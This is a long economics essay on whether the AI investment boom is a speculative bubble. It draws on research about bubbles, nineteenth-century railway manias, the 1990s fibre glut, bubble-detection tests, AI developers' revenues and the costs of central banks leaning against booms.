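Inventors keep only part of the value they create, because customers can value a product at more than its price and other inventors borrow the idea. Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow explained around 1960 why this leads private companies to invest too little in research. In 2013 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated that society's return on corporate research was at least twice the companies' own.

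Suppose a project costs $100 million, would earn its owner $80 million and would be worth another $120 million to everyone else. No sensible investor would fund it, although its total value is twice its cost. But if excited investors value a founder's company at $110 million, the founder can sell it to them and use the money to build the project. The shareholders lose $30 million, the founder gains $10 million and everyone else gains $120 million. The bubble works like a research subsidy paid by shareholders instead of taxpayers.

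Olivier (2000), in *Growth-Enhancing Bubbles*, models this intuition. In it, a bubble in shares raises the market value of firms, so people start more of them, and investment and growth rise, while speculation in other assets slows growth. The result supports speculation in AI companies but not in, say, land with a good grid connection. But the model leaves out the main harm policymakers fear, a surprise crash, because its bubble follows a known path.

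Martin and Ventura, in *Economic Growth with Bubbles*, describe another way a bubble can raise growth. People with good projects often cannot raise enough money, for instance because a lender cannot repossess an idea. In a bubble they can sell overpriced shares to people who have savings but no good projects of their own, so the money moves to better uses. This argument fits AI start-ups well but fits Alphabet and Microsoft poorly, since both could pay for their best projects before the boom began.

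### Patents in bubble years

Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022), in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, tested part of this argument with more than a million American patents. They counted an industry as being in a bubble if its shares had at least doubled and had beaten the market by 100 percentage points over two years, and had risen by more than half over five years. Between 1962 and 2017, 74 industry-years met this definition, though they accept that some were probably justified booms.

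Bubbles came with more invention, with about 15% more patents in a given technology during bubble years. A company's shares also gained about 30% more value in the three days after it received a patent than they normally would for a comparable one. For all of a firm's patents in a year, the gain was 40% to 50% larger than normal. But over the next five years, these patents brought their owners no more profit, sales or productivity than usual.

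Outside bubbles, a company's sales and market value both tended to fall when its competitors invented more. During bubbles, its sales fell just as much, but its market value hardly changed.

Haddad and colleagues attribute both findings to investors' disagreement over which firm will win. Suppose everyone agrees that the market for AI models is worth $1 trillion and that one of two developers will capture all of it. Each developer's shareholders think it has an 80% chance of winning. The stock market then values each company at $800 billion, or $1.6 trillion for the two together. When one announces a breakthrough, the other's shares barely fall, because its shareholders still think the rival is unlikely to win.

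From this model, Haddad and colleagues derive the best tax on new firms. In simplified notation, it is

tax = 1 − (1 + s) / m

where m is a firm's market value divided by the value that its profits will justify, and s is the firm's effect on everyone else, as a share of that justified value. If m is 1.4 and each new firm takes business worth 20% of its own value from rivals, s is −0.2 and the tax is 43% of the firm's price. They conclude that innovation policy should lean against a bubble.

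But in the main version of their model, new firms only harm one another, so the formula always gives a tax. In their data, firms also gain from shared knowledge, and this gain looks larger than the harm. When firms working on related technologies had accumulated 10% more research, a company's sales were about 1.6% to 1.9% higher. The same increase among its direct competitors lowered its sales by only 0.2% to 0.4%. If society's total return is twice the firm's own, as Bloom and his co-authors suggest, the net gain to others equals the firm's own return (s = +1), and the formula gives a subsidy of 43% in the middle of a bubble. It switches from a tax to a subsidy when that net gain passes 40% of the firm's own return.

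This calculation stretches the formula, but it shows where the disagreement lies. Bloom and his co-authors measured the return on research, whereas most of the money in the AI boom buys buildings and equipment. A better way to train a model can spread to every developer, while the tenth data centre running similar models in the same region may mostly take customers from the other nine. The economic case for tolerating a bubble is therefore much stronger for AI research than for AI construction.

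### Railways in the 1840s

Histories of productive bubbles tend to begin with technologies that succeeded, but Haddad and colleagues describe one that failed in *How Speculation Affects the Market and Outcome-Based Values of Innovation* (2022). After a 1686 expedition recovered 34 tons of sunken Spanish treasure, English investors rushed into companies with new salvage devices, and inventors registered 17 patents in three years. Later expeditions found little more than a few cannons.

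The British railway mania of the 1840s is the best case for the other side. The mathematician and historian Andrew Odlyzko estimates that investors put about £160 million into it, and that investment in the manias of the 1840s and 1860s each came to 15% to 20% of a year's GDP. The hyperscalers' spending in 2025 and planned spending for 2026 together come to less than 4% of one year's American GDP.

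Promoters had promised that lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and take in £2,000 a mile each year, a gross return of 10%. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) finds that costs ran 50% to 100% over the estimates, while most new lines took in only £1,000 to £1,500 a mile. That is a return of 2.5% to 5% before the cost of drivers, coal or repairs. An index of railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. The novelist Charlotte Brontë, who lost heavily herself, wrote that many people were "deprived almost of their daily bread".

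Janeway writes that the companies behind such networks went bust. Britain's main railways survived, though they paid lower dividends. The country's network grew from 2,240 miles in 1844 to 6,621 in 1850, and trains still use many of those lines.

It is harder to judge how much of this benefit came from the bubble. Earlier lines had made money for their investors, so companies would probably have built many of the same routes without it, but later and with fewer duplicates. The bubble's net benefit was therefore the value of having those routes sooner, minus the waste.

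During Britain's railway mania of the 1860s, a letter writer to *The Times* argued that even overpriced lines that ruined their investors were a net gain to the nation. If Parliament stopped people from building railways, they would probably put the money into something less useful. The newspaper later condemned a process that had "inflicted ruin on innocent people". *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) quotes both.

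His account of the two manias also suggests that investors can build a great deal of infrastructure under a limit on borrowing. Before the 1860s, Parliament generally limited a railway's loans to a quarter of its capital, mainly to make sure that companies finished their lines and kept them open. Shareholders therefore bore most of the losses of the 1840s. In the 1860s Parliament relaxed some rules, and financiers found ways round others. Railways added about as much track as in the 1840s, but with more debt and opaque accounts. The boom ended with the failure of the finance house Overend, Gurney in 1866 and a crash in railway shares in 1867.

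### Fibre in the 1990s

American telecom companies invested more than $500 billion, much of it borrowed, in the five years after a 1996 law opened their industry to competition. By estimates from the early 2000s, less than 5% of their fibre-optic cable was in use. Global Crossing, whose network reached 27 countries, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom, one of the largest companies, failed that July. At the end of 2003 a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million, which valued the whole business at about $400 million.

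The new owners did not have to earn back what the cables had cost, so they could sell capacity cheaply. Stratechery argues that nearly free fibre made today's nearly free internet possible. The cables stayed useful because buried fibre ages slowly. The lasers and receivers at each end dated quickly, but operators could multiply a cable's capacity by fitting better ones, without paying to bury new fibre.

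The bubble also left inventions behind. In 1999 Microsoft, competing with a rival browser maker, added a feature to Internet Explorer that lets a web page fetch new data without reloading. Browser-based email, maps and office software later depended on it.

### How long AI assets last

AI chips resemble the lasers more than the cables. Hyperscalers mostly spread the cost of servers over five or six years. The Price of Thinking's *The boom* reports that Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, thinks two or three years is more realistic. It compares these figures with a century for rails and decades for fibre. The assumed lifespan also affects reported profits. A company that buys $60 billion of chips records a cost of $10 billion a year if it assumes they will last six years and $20 billion if it assumes three.

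The companies disagree about how long their servers will last. From January 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years.

Those who expect AI chips to have long useful lives point to old chips that still earn money. In November 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said that its Nvidia chips of a type introduced in 2020 were fully booked. It had also re-let a batch of a newer type at about 95% of the original price. Sceptics can answer that customers will rent even old chips during a shortage. CoreWeave's figures are good evidence that chips do not physically wear out in three years, but weak evidence of how much they would rent for after a crash.

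A chip's useful life also depends on whether power or chips are scarcer. If a site's electricity supply is fixed and new chips do three times as much work per unit of power, the owner can triple output by replacing old chips that still work. If power is plentiful and chips are scarce, the owner will run old and new chips together. In late 2025 Microsoft's finance chief and Amazon's chief executive both described power, or the space to put chips in, as the tighter limit, which favours early scrapping.

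After a crash, few companies would be buying new chips, and old ones would be worth running as long as the rental income covered the electricity. A chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, costs about 11 cents an hour to run at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Someone who bought it from a bankrupt owner for almost nothing could rent it out for 50 cents an hour and make a profit. Universities and small companies would get very cheap computing, but only for several years.

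Several years may be too short, because the most valuable uses of earlier infrastructure came late. Janeway counts 44 years from the start of America's first railway to the founding of the country's pioneering mail-order retailer, and about half a century from Thomas Edison's first power station to the surge in factory productivity. People have taken up AI much faster. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and OpenAI's "DevDay 2026 Recap" gives 1.2 billion for September 2026. Businesses have been slower to profit from it. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, "The state of AI in 2026", 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than in the previous survey. If companies need ten years to reorganise around AI, they will be using chips that have not been built yet.

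The buildings and power connections could still be there after a bust. Microsoft's finance chief said they last 15 to 20 years. But they are a shrinking share of the company's capital spending. Microsoft put the share going to short-lived equipment at about half in October 2025 and about two-thirds in January 2026. By contrast, much of the cost of a railway went into land, embankments and bridges.

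Stratechery puts the most hope in new inventions, which never wear out, but considers power stations the most useful of the boom's physical assets. American electricity generation had barely grown for two decades, but Amazon alone added 3.8 gigawatts of capacity for its data centres in a year. A power station connected to the grid can serve homes and factories if the data centre closes, although a gas turbine built for one remote campus may have no other customer. Chip factories should also outlast a crash. Levin notes that new memory plants from Micron and SK hynix are due in 2027 and 2028. If AI demand collapsed, those plants would benefit buyers of personal computers and related equipment, which cost 9.7% more in October than a year earlier.

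Trained models become outdated even faster than chips, since a leading model often keeps its lead for only weeks. A bankrupt developer's best model would therefore sell for little within a year. But the methods used to train it would survive in published research and in the knowledge of engineers who found other jobs, so the next developer would not have to pay for the failed experiments again.

### If one country holds back alone

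Supporters of the boom add that a country that restrains it will fall behind others. Warsh wrote in a November 2025 newspaper column, months before taking over at the Fed, that AI would be "bolstering American competitiveness". Developers can put data centres wherever there is electricity and money, and engineers follow the work. The country with the most computing power can train the best models, earn the income from selling them and use them for defence. Holding back would not protect a country from a crash either, because its banks and pension funds would still own shares in foreign AI companies. The argument is strongest for Britain and the euro area, where little of the construction takes place and restraint would change little except its location.

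A modest reduction in American data center construction would still leave the United States with a very large lead over China in computing. One-tenth of the four hyperscalers' planned spending for 2026 is about $74 billion. In February 2025 Alibaba, one of China's largest technology groups, pledged about $53 billion over three years, though it later said it would spend more. Money is not the only thing that decides the race, since China's best openly released models are still only some months behind the American leaders. But a modest reduction would fall mainly on indebted developers, because the hyperscalers respond least to higher borrowing costs.

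The stronger reply is that a crash could end a country's lead sooner than restraint would. Global Crossing came under foreign control because it had borrowed too much, and a Hong Kong company withdrew from the purchase only after American officials raised security concerns. An AI developer that suddenly loses its funding has to lay off its researchers and sell its computing contracts to whoever has cash, and a rival government that can wait years for a return would be an obvious buyer.

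That reply is weaker if AI begins to speed up AI research. A lead of a few months could then grow, and a country that accepted a short delay to avoid a crash might never catch up. People who want to slow AI for safety reasons would welcome the delay. But the race gives little reason to oppose limits on leverage. Requiring shareholders to put up more of the money for a data centre may cancel the weakest projects, but it also makes American lenders better able to absorb a loss, which doesn't help foreign competitors.

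## Can a bubble be identified while it is growing?

People who would let the AI boom run and people who would restrain it see the same share prices but disagree about how much income AI companies will earn. Small differences between forecasts of that income produce large differences in the estimated value of a share, which is the main reason officials struggle to recognise a bubble before it bursts.

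### Small changes in growth, large changes in value

If an asset's income grows at the same rate g every year forever, and investors want a return of r, the sum that gives its fundamental value simplifies to

value = next year's income / (r − g)

Suppose investors want a return of 9% a year. If they expect a share's income to grow by 5% a year, they should pay 25 times next year's income. At 6% growth they should pay about 33 times, and at 7%, 50 times. A share price can therefore double without a bubble if investors raise their forecast of long-run growth from 5% to 7%. It can also fall by a third when they cut the forecast from 7% to 6%, even if nobody bought the share hoping to resell it.

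A company's past accounts rarely show which forecast of its profit growth is right. If growth averages 6% a year but is typically ten points above or below that in any one year, ten years of accounts give the average only to within about three points, which is too imprecise to distinguish 5% from 7%. Most AI developers have had significant revenue for less than five years.

Uncertainty about growth can justify a higher share price. If investors require a 9% return, a share with an even chance of 5% or 7% growth is worth 37.5 times income on average, compared with about 33 times if growth were certain to be 6%, because the good outcome adds more value than the bad one removes. Pastor and Veronesi (2004) used this reasoning in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* to argue that dotcom-era technology shares were not necessarily overpriced.

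In their simplest example, investors require a 20% annual return and pay 50 times next year's dividend. If they know how fast the dividend will grow, the rate has to be 18% a year to justify that price. If they are unsure, with a standard deviation of four percentage points, the average needs to be only about 13%. But the possible growth rates run from about 6% to just under 20%, so much of the value comes from a small chance that the company will grow forever at almost the 20% a year that investors require.

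Their full model avoids this by assuming that a company's unusual profits fade slowly and end when competitors arrive. They worked backwards from the Nasdaq index's record close of 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000 to find how unsure investors must have been about future profits. That uncertainty was high but plausible, because it would also make share prices swing about as much as they did. By October 2002 the index had fallen 78%, to 1,114. On this account, such a crash can happen because investors learn something disappointing, even if they priced shares sensibly beforehand.

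Pastor and Veronesi argue that share prices in 2000 do not prove investors were irrational, though they do not claim that investors were fully rational. Their argument may apply more strongly in 2026. Uncertainty adds most to a share's value when investors demand little extra return for risk, and that extra return is now near the bottom of its historical range. The argument applies better to a young AI developer than to Microsoft, whose older businesses have long records.

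### Most booms do not end in a bust

Posen (2010), in *Do We Know What We Need to Know*, a speech given while a member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, presented evidence that officials would be wrong to assume that unusually fast price rises usually end badly. Posen and two colleagues looked for booms in share and house prices in 17 rich countries since the 1970s. Only 12 of the 50 share booms they found led to a bust within two years, or 13 of 51 under a second definition of a boom. Housing booms ended badly somewhat more often, in 16 of 42 cases under the first definition.

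A central bank that acted against every share boom would therefore have interrupted about three harmless booms for each one that led to a bust. It would also often have acted too late, because Posen's methods identify a boom only after more than a year of unusual price growth, most share booms end within two years, and rate rises take time to work.

Posen's team also looked for early warnings in measures of interest rates, credit, investment and trade. Few of these measures predicted even half of the booms or busts. Low interest rates were a poor predictor. Business investment was among the better ones, but Posen did not think it reliable either. It is growing fast now.

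Posen said these results should also worry people who prefer macroprudential policy to interest rates. This concern applies to the extra capital that regulators require banks to hold in booms, because someone has to decide when a boom is under way. It applies less to permanent rules, such as a cap on lending to one borrower, which are in force whether or not anyone has spotted a bubble.

### A test for explosive prices

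Statisticians have tried to replace judgement with a formal test. *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1* (Phillips, Shi and Yu, 2013) sets out the best-known one, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas routinely applies to house prices around the world. People will pay more than an asset's fundamental value only if they expect the excess to grow at least as fast as money in a safe investment. A bubble must therefore grow at a compound rate, which dividends normally do not, and the test relies on this difference.

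Let y be the ratio of share prices to dividends. The test estimates

change in y this month = α + β × (y last month) + effects of recent changes + noise

If β is zero, the level of y does not help predict its next change, which is how share prices normally behave. If β is negative, y tends to return to its average. If β is positive, y rises faster the higher it gets, which counts as explosive in this test. With β at 0.02 and the other terms at zero, a ratio of 50 would rise by 1 in the next month and a ratio of 100 would rise by 2. Either ratio would double in about three years.

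Phillips and colleagues estimate β over every possible stretch of the data above a minimum length, because a single estimate covering a century would blend the booms with the crashes and probably fail to detect a bubble. For 50 years of monthly data with a minimum of about four years, that means roughly 158,000 estimates. They divide each estimate by its margin of error and compare the largest result with a threshold that series without a bubble would exceed by luck only 5% of the time.

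To date a bubble, researchers fix the last month of a stretch of price data and calculate a test result from every earlier starting month. The bubble begins in the first month whose largest result passes the threshold, and ends when the largest result drops back below it. An official can repeat the test each month as new prices arrive.

Applied to American share prices from 1871 to 2010, the test flagged the booms that ended in 1929 and 2000, the rise of 1954 and the run-up to the crash of October 1987. It also flagged the banking panic of 1907 and the crash of 1974, so a positive result sometimes marks a slump. An older version of the test, which kept the starting month fixed, found only two episodes in that period.

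A positive result means that prices have been growing explosively relative to dividends, but it does not establish why. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the return investors demand can produce the same pattern, and they offer the test as a warning that calls for further investigation. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) adds that the income itself may be growing explosively, especially in a young technology such as AI.

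### What the test finds in AI shares

Several research teams have applied the test or a variant of it to AI, with conflicting results. Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, examined the Nasdaq and the seven largest American technology companies from January 2017 to January 2025. They found that speculative bubbles persisted after December 2022 in the index and in all seven companies except Apple. In a 2026 follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation*, they again reported clear signs of exuberance, concentrated in a few stocks such as Nvidia.

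Share prices swing more widely in some periods than in others, but the standard threshold for identifying a bubble ignores this. Sarkar and Wells (2026) adjusted for it in *Is There an AI Bubble?* and found that the older methods often flag too many companies. They found that Nvidia's explosive phase lasted only from January to August 2024, and that the strongest signs of a bubble in the current cycle were in Alphabet and in TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips.

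Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, simulated economies in which a new technology temporarily raises dividend growth and there is no speculation. A bubble test with a 5% false-alarm rate should flag one simulation in twenty, but it flagged 93% when applied to share prices and 100% when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends. Investors in these simulations correctly expect higher dividends and bid up prices in advance, and the test cannot distinguish this from a bubble.

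Chen and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of technology from real prices. They estimated how the Nasdaq moved with investment in information technology, patents and productivity between 2006 and 2019, and used that relationship to predict the index from 2020 to 2025. The actual index was on average about 17% below the prediction, and the gap did not grow explosively. Among the seven big companies, only Tesla's and Apple's share prices still looked explosive after a similar adjustment.

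This result depends on treating technology investment as a sign of true value. Chen and colleagues estimate that the Nasdaq is about 23% higher when investment in information technology is 10% higher. If companies are building too many data centres, the excess investment raises the predicted index and makes high prices look justified. Patents have the same weakness as a measure, since Haddad and colleagues found that companies patent more during bubbles. Chen and colleagues accept that their method may therefore hide part of a bubble, although dropping any one of the measures did not change the result. Their data also end in December 2025, before most of this year's borrowing.

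The teams disagree even about the unadjusted Nasdaq. Chen and colleagues found no explosive episode in the index after 2000, whereas Basele and colleagues found one after December 2022. Sample length may explain part of the difference. The first team's data begin in 1975 and the second's in 2017. A high result is more likely to occur by chance in a longer sample, so the test needs a higher threshold.

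The dotcom bubble has had a quarter of a century of study, and versions of the test still date its beginning very differently.

| Version of the test | Nasdaq bubble begins | Months before the March 2000 peak |
|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and Wells, adjusted for changing volatility | April 1995 | 59 |
| Original version from 2011 | June 1995 | 57 |
| Phillips, Shi and Yu's version, run by Chen and colleagues | November 1999 | 4 |
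| Chen and colleagues, with technology removed | December 1999 | 3 |

An official following the first version would have acted almost five years before the peak, while a rate rise based on the last version would barely have begun to affect the economy when prices fell.

### Industries that doubled

Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel prize for work on asset prices, doubts that bubbles exist in any useful sense. He defines a bubble as an irrational rise that implies a predictable fall, and says nobody has found a way to predict the falls. Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested this claim in *Bubbles for Fama* (2017), using American share prices from 1926 to 2014.

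"Bubbles for Fama" found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years, using the same conditions as Haddad and colleagues. In 21 of them the shares then crashed, meaning they fell by 40% or more from a peak at some point in the next two years.

On average, Fama was right. The 40 industries gained 7% in the following year and nothing over two years, much like the market. Some kept rising. Health care shares, for example, doubled between April 1976 and April 1978 and then gained more than 65% a year for three years. An investor who sold every industry that doubled would not have profited.

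Officials, unlike investors, care more about the chance of a crash than about the average return, and that chance rose steeply with the size of the run-up. Greenwood and colleagues found a similar pattern in shares in other countries from 1985 to 2014.

| Rise over two years | American industries that then crashed | Foreign industries that then crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 36% |
| 100% | 53% | 50% |
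| 150% | 80% | 67% |

An American industry normally had a 14% chance of crashing in any two years, and a foreign one had a 24% chance. These odds are much worse than Posen's, partly because Posen counted milder booms in whole national markets.

The price rise was a poor guide to when a crash would come. In the 21 American cases that crashed, prices peaked on average about six months after they met the conditions, and about 30% higher. An index of an industry's shares that had doubled from 100 to 200 would on average have climbed to 260, then stood at about 116 two years after meeting the conditions. The wait for the peak varied widely. German technology shares peaked 23 months after meeting the conditions, while Swiss ones peaked just as they met them. The fall was usually abrupt, and in 17 of the 21 cases the industry lost at least 20% in a single month.

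Other signals improved the odds of predicting a crash. Run-ups that ended in a crash more often had increasingly volatile prices, many new share issues, a late acceleration in prices, and newer companies' shares rising faster than older ones'. Crashes were also more likely when prices were high relative to earnings across the whole market. Heavy trading did not help predict a crash, because it also accompanied run-ups that did not end in one. Sales growth did not help either in the American data, so strong revenue did not show that an industry was safe.

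Some of these signs are visible in AI. Volatility has risen, and Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares in November. But most of the new money in the boom has come from debt, which worries central banks most and which Greenwood and colleagues did not measure. Their sample is also effectively smaller than 40 cases because several belong to the same boom, including four from computing and electronics in the late 1990s.

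### The warning of December 1996

On 5 December 1996, Greenspan asked a Washington audience, "how do we know when irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values". The question was one sentence in a long lecture on central banking, published as *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society* (1996), and he did not answer it. Listeners still took it as a warning that shares were too expensive.

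*Alan Greenspan’s ‘irrational exuberance,’ then and now*, from the Washington think tank R Street, tracks the inflation-adjusted Nasdaq after Greenspan's speech. The index nearly tripled, from 1,392 on the day of the speech to 4,106 at the end of 1999. By September 2001 it was back where it had started, and in February 2009, during the financial crisis, it was 21% below that level.

A central bank that raised rates because of the warning would have had to defend the increase for more than three years while prices climbed, companies hired and critics pointed to both. Robert Rubin, then Treasury secretary, had told Greenspan that talking about share prices would damage his credibility. According to R Street, the best time for the warning would have been November 1998, but nobody could have known that then.

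The later crash is also weaker evidence for the warning than it appears. If an index triples and then returns to its starting point, people who bought in 1996 may have paid a fair price even though those who bought in 1999 paid too much. Most of the damage came from overpricing that developed after the speech. A central bank that tried to restrain share prices in 1996 would mainly have been betting that the market would become more extreme, rather than correcting a price that was already wrong.

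Greenspan also said in the speech that central bankers need not worry about a bursting bubble if it does not threaten production, jobs and price stability. He gave the crash of 1987 as an example of one that did little harm.

### What AI would have to earn

Share prices are an indirect way to judge the boom. A more direct one is to ask what income the data centres must produce to repay their cost. If a company spends K on equipment that lasts n years and wants a return of r, it needs the same sum every year equal to

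K × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

To recover the full $740 billion planned for 2026 and earn a 10% return, the four largest hyperscalers need about $195 billion a year for five years, or about $298 billion a year for three years. The amount depends heavily on how long chips remain useful, which is disputed.

Both figures are probably too high for AI alone. *AI Bubble*, from the Shanghai business school CEIBS, notes that the companies' totals include other infrastructure. Assuming a third of the money goes into buildings and power connections that last 15 years, the requirement falls to about $163 billion a year if chips last five years and $231 billion if they last three.

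However, the $195 billion is the cash needed after paying for electricity, staff and repairs. If those take 40% of revenue, the companies need sales of about $325 billion. That is also the requirement for only one year's spending. If the companies spend $740 billion every year on equipment that lasts five years, then by the fifth year they are recovering the cost of five years' spending at once and need about $976 billion of cash that year, or $1.6 trillion of sales.

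### What AI earns now

The clearest revenue figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest AI developers. They usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue projected over a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, puts their combined run rate at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, and few companies of this size have ever grown so fast.

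OpenAI's growth has since stalled. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended November with $50 billion of annualised revenue, the same as two months earlier and 20% below what it had hoped for. Insiders blamed a disappointing new model and customers who had not increased their spending. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses.

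OpenAI's November figure and Anthropic's run rate of $65 billion at the end of July add up to $115 billion, and Anthropic has probably grown since. This is about a third of the $325 billion of sales that one year's spending requires. If combined revenue doubled every year, it would reach $325 billion in about a year and a half. At 50% annual growth, it would take two and a half years, which is half the life of the chips. Reaching $1.6 trillion would take almost four years of doubling, or more than six years at 50% growth.

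The comparison leaves out what the hyperscalers earn from AI in their own advertising, search and cloud services. These earnings could be large, and the companies do not report most of them separately. But adding their cloud revenue to the developers' revenue would count some money twice. When a customer pays OpenAI $1 and OpenAI pays 60 cents of it to a cloud company for computing, the two companies together report $1.60 of AI revenue.

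Run rates are also less strictly defined than audited revenue. OpenAI's run rate combines active subscriptions with a forecast of how much customers will use its products. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected $10.9 billion of revenue in the second quarter. That amounts to less than $44 billion a year, a third below the run rate reported a few weeks after the quarter ended. Fast growth would explain the gap, which would disappear if growth stopped.

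Anthropic's share price shows how much a valuation can depend on expected growth. Investors who bought at the offer price in November valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Suppose they want a return of 9% a year and will receive nothing for three years. If they then expect income to grow by 5% a year forever, Anthropic will need to earn about $78 billion a year. At a profit margin of 30%, that takes $259 billion of revenue, four times the July run rate. If they expect 7% growth forever, both figures halve. By 4 December the shares stood about 45% above the offer price, according to Forlini, which raises all these requirements by 45%.

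### Adoption and capability

Surveys of business use give a mixed picture of whether revenue will grow that much. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's December 2026 article "Goldman crunches the layoff math", and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. An earlier McKinsey survey found that 88% of companies used AI regularly. The results differ mainly because McKinsey surveyed many large companies, while the Census Bureau also surveys small shops and builders.

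The Census share has risen only gradually, but developers' revenue more than tripled in eight months. Most of the growth must therefore have come from existing customers spending more, which makes the growth easier to reverse. Most companies in McKinsey's August survey did not report any effect on operating profit. A company can keep paying for a tool that does not yet raise its profits, but it probably cannot keep increasing what it spends.

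The best argument for high forecasts is how fast the technology is improving. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the "Remote Labor Index" in October 2025 to test AI agents on real freelance projects, and the best agent at the time matched human professionals on 2.5% of them. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. If AI can do a large share of the work that companies now pay people to do, sales of $1.6 trillion would be plausible, because that is a small part of the world's wage bill.

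Better models may not earn their developers the money, however. Several companies sell models of similar quality, and each new release lowers what customers will pay for the previous one. OpenAI's revenue flattened in the same autumn that capabilities advanced quickly. The gains may go mostly to the businesses that use AI, as they went to the users of railways and fibre, and the data centres might not repay their cost.

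### How circular financing clouds the figures

Circular financing makes the earnings test harder to apply because suppliers count investors' money as sales. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter, and its run rate implies revenue of about $12.5 billion, so its costs were around $26 billion and customers covered less than half of them. Its suppliers still report what it pays them as revenue, even though part of the money came from suppliers that own stakes in OpenAI. An official who wants to measure demand for AI should count only what customers outside this circular financing pay.

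Accounting rules can inflate profits even when no supplier funds its customer. If a cloud company buys $60 billion of chips that it expects to last six years, the chipmaker reports $60 billion of sales that year, but the buyer records a cost of only $10 billion. Their combined profits rise by $50 billion, less the cost of making the chips, before counting any income from using them. The buyer records the other $50 billion over the next five years. While spending keeps growing, new sales exceed the costs recorded for earlier purchases, so profits across the sector look healthy. When spending stops, the chipmaker loses those sales, but the buyer still has to record the remaining costs.

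This can hide a bubble from anyone who looks only at the ratio of prices to earnings. In March, Fortune (2026) quoted an analyst who suggested that "the bubble actually may be in the earnings themselves". If half of a chipmaker's profits depend on a building boom that cannot last, a reasonable-looking price of 25 times its current profits is 50 times what it will earn after the boom. The fall in the S&P 500's ratio of prices to forecast profits over the past year is therefore only partly reassuring.

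### Acting on a probability

None of these methods can show that AI is or is not a bubble, but officials can act on a probability if they also estimate what each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the chance of a crash, C the cost of acting when no crash was coming, and M the extra damage from failing to act before one. Acting is worthwhile if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means that p must exceed

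C / (C + M)

The required probability depends on the measure. The costs in the table are invented, to show how the rule works.

| Measure | C, cost of a false alarm | M, cost of failing to act | Act if the chance of a crash exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller disclosure of guarantees | $1 billion | $20 billion | 5% |
| Interest rates half a point higher | $50 billion | $100 billion | 33% |
| Interest rates high enough to end the boom | $300 billion | $200 billion | 60% |

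In Posen's data, 24% of share booms led to a bust, which would justify only the disclosure rule. In Greenwood and colleagues' data, 53% of industries whose share prices had doubled went on to crash, which would also justify the modest rate rise. Neither frequency would justify raising interest rates enough to end the boom. Policymakers don't need to settle whether AI is a bubble before adopting the disclosure rule, because it is worthwhile if the chance of a crash is at least 5%, which is below the normal chance in any industry.

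Posen objected that officials would stop three harmless booms for every dangerous one. That objection is decisive only if the two mistakes do about the same harm. If failing to act does more than three times as much harm as a false alarm, it is reasonable to act on a one-in-four chance that a boom is dangerous. But the harm from failing to act includes only the damage that a measure would have prevented, not the whole damage from a crash. Posen had also argued that interest rates do not dependably influence asset prices. If so, a rate rise would prevent almost no damage, and even a high probability of a crash would not justify one.

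M is also easier to study than fundamental value, because while prices are still rising, regulators can find out who would lose money if prices fell. Greenspan's 1996 remark about bubbles that do not threaten the wider economy was in effect a claim that M is sometimes small.

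## What does leaning cost, and does it prevent crashes?

A rate rise during a boom puts some people out of work whether or not a crash was coming, so its defenders have to show that it prevents enough damage to make up for the lost jobs. Lars Svensson's *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Leaning Against the Wind* (2016), the best-known attempt to weigh the two, concludes that the harm from leaning far outweighs its benefits. People who reject that conclusion can still use the method, which is simple enough to redo with other numbers.

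### Svensson's calculation

Let u be unemployment above the level the central bank wants, D the extra unemployment that a financial crisis brings, and p the chance of being in a crisis at a given time. Svensson measures harm by the square of excess unemployment, because ten points of it does more than twice as much harm as five. The expected loss is

(1 − p) × u² + p × (u + D)²

Suppose that u starts at zero, a crisis adds five points, and leaning adds half a point. In normal times, leaning raises the loss from 0 to 0.25. In a crisis, it raises u from 5 to 5.5 and the loss from 25 to 30.25, an increase 21 times as large. Earlier studies had mostly left out the cost of leaning during a crisis, because they assumed that any crisis would begin after the effect of the rate rise had worn off.

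The benefit is that higher rates may make a crisis less likely. Starting from u = 0, a small rise in rates adds 2 × p × D × (du/di) to the expected loss, where du/di is the extra unemployment from one point on interest rates. It also saves D² for every unit by which p falls. Leaning therefore pays only if one point on interest rates cuts p by more than

2 × p × (du/di) / D

With p at 6%, D at 5 points and du/di at 0.5, the break-even fall in the risk of a crisis is 2 × 0.06 × 0.5 / 5, or 1.2 percentage points for each point on interest rates. That is a fifth of the risk. This rate applies only to the first small increase. A full one-point rise would have to cut the risk by about 1.8 points, because each further step starts from higher unemployment.

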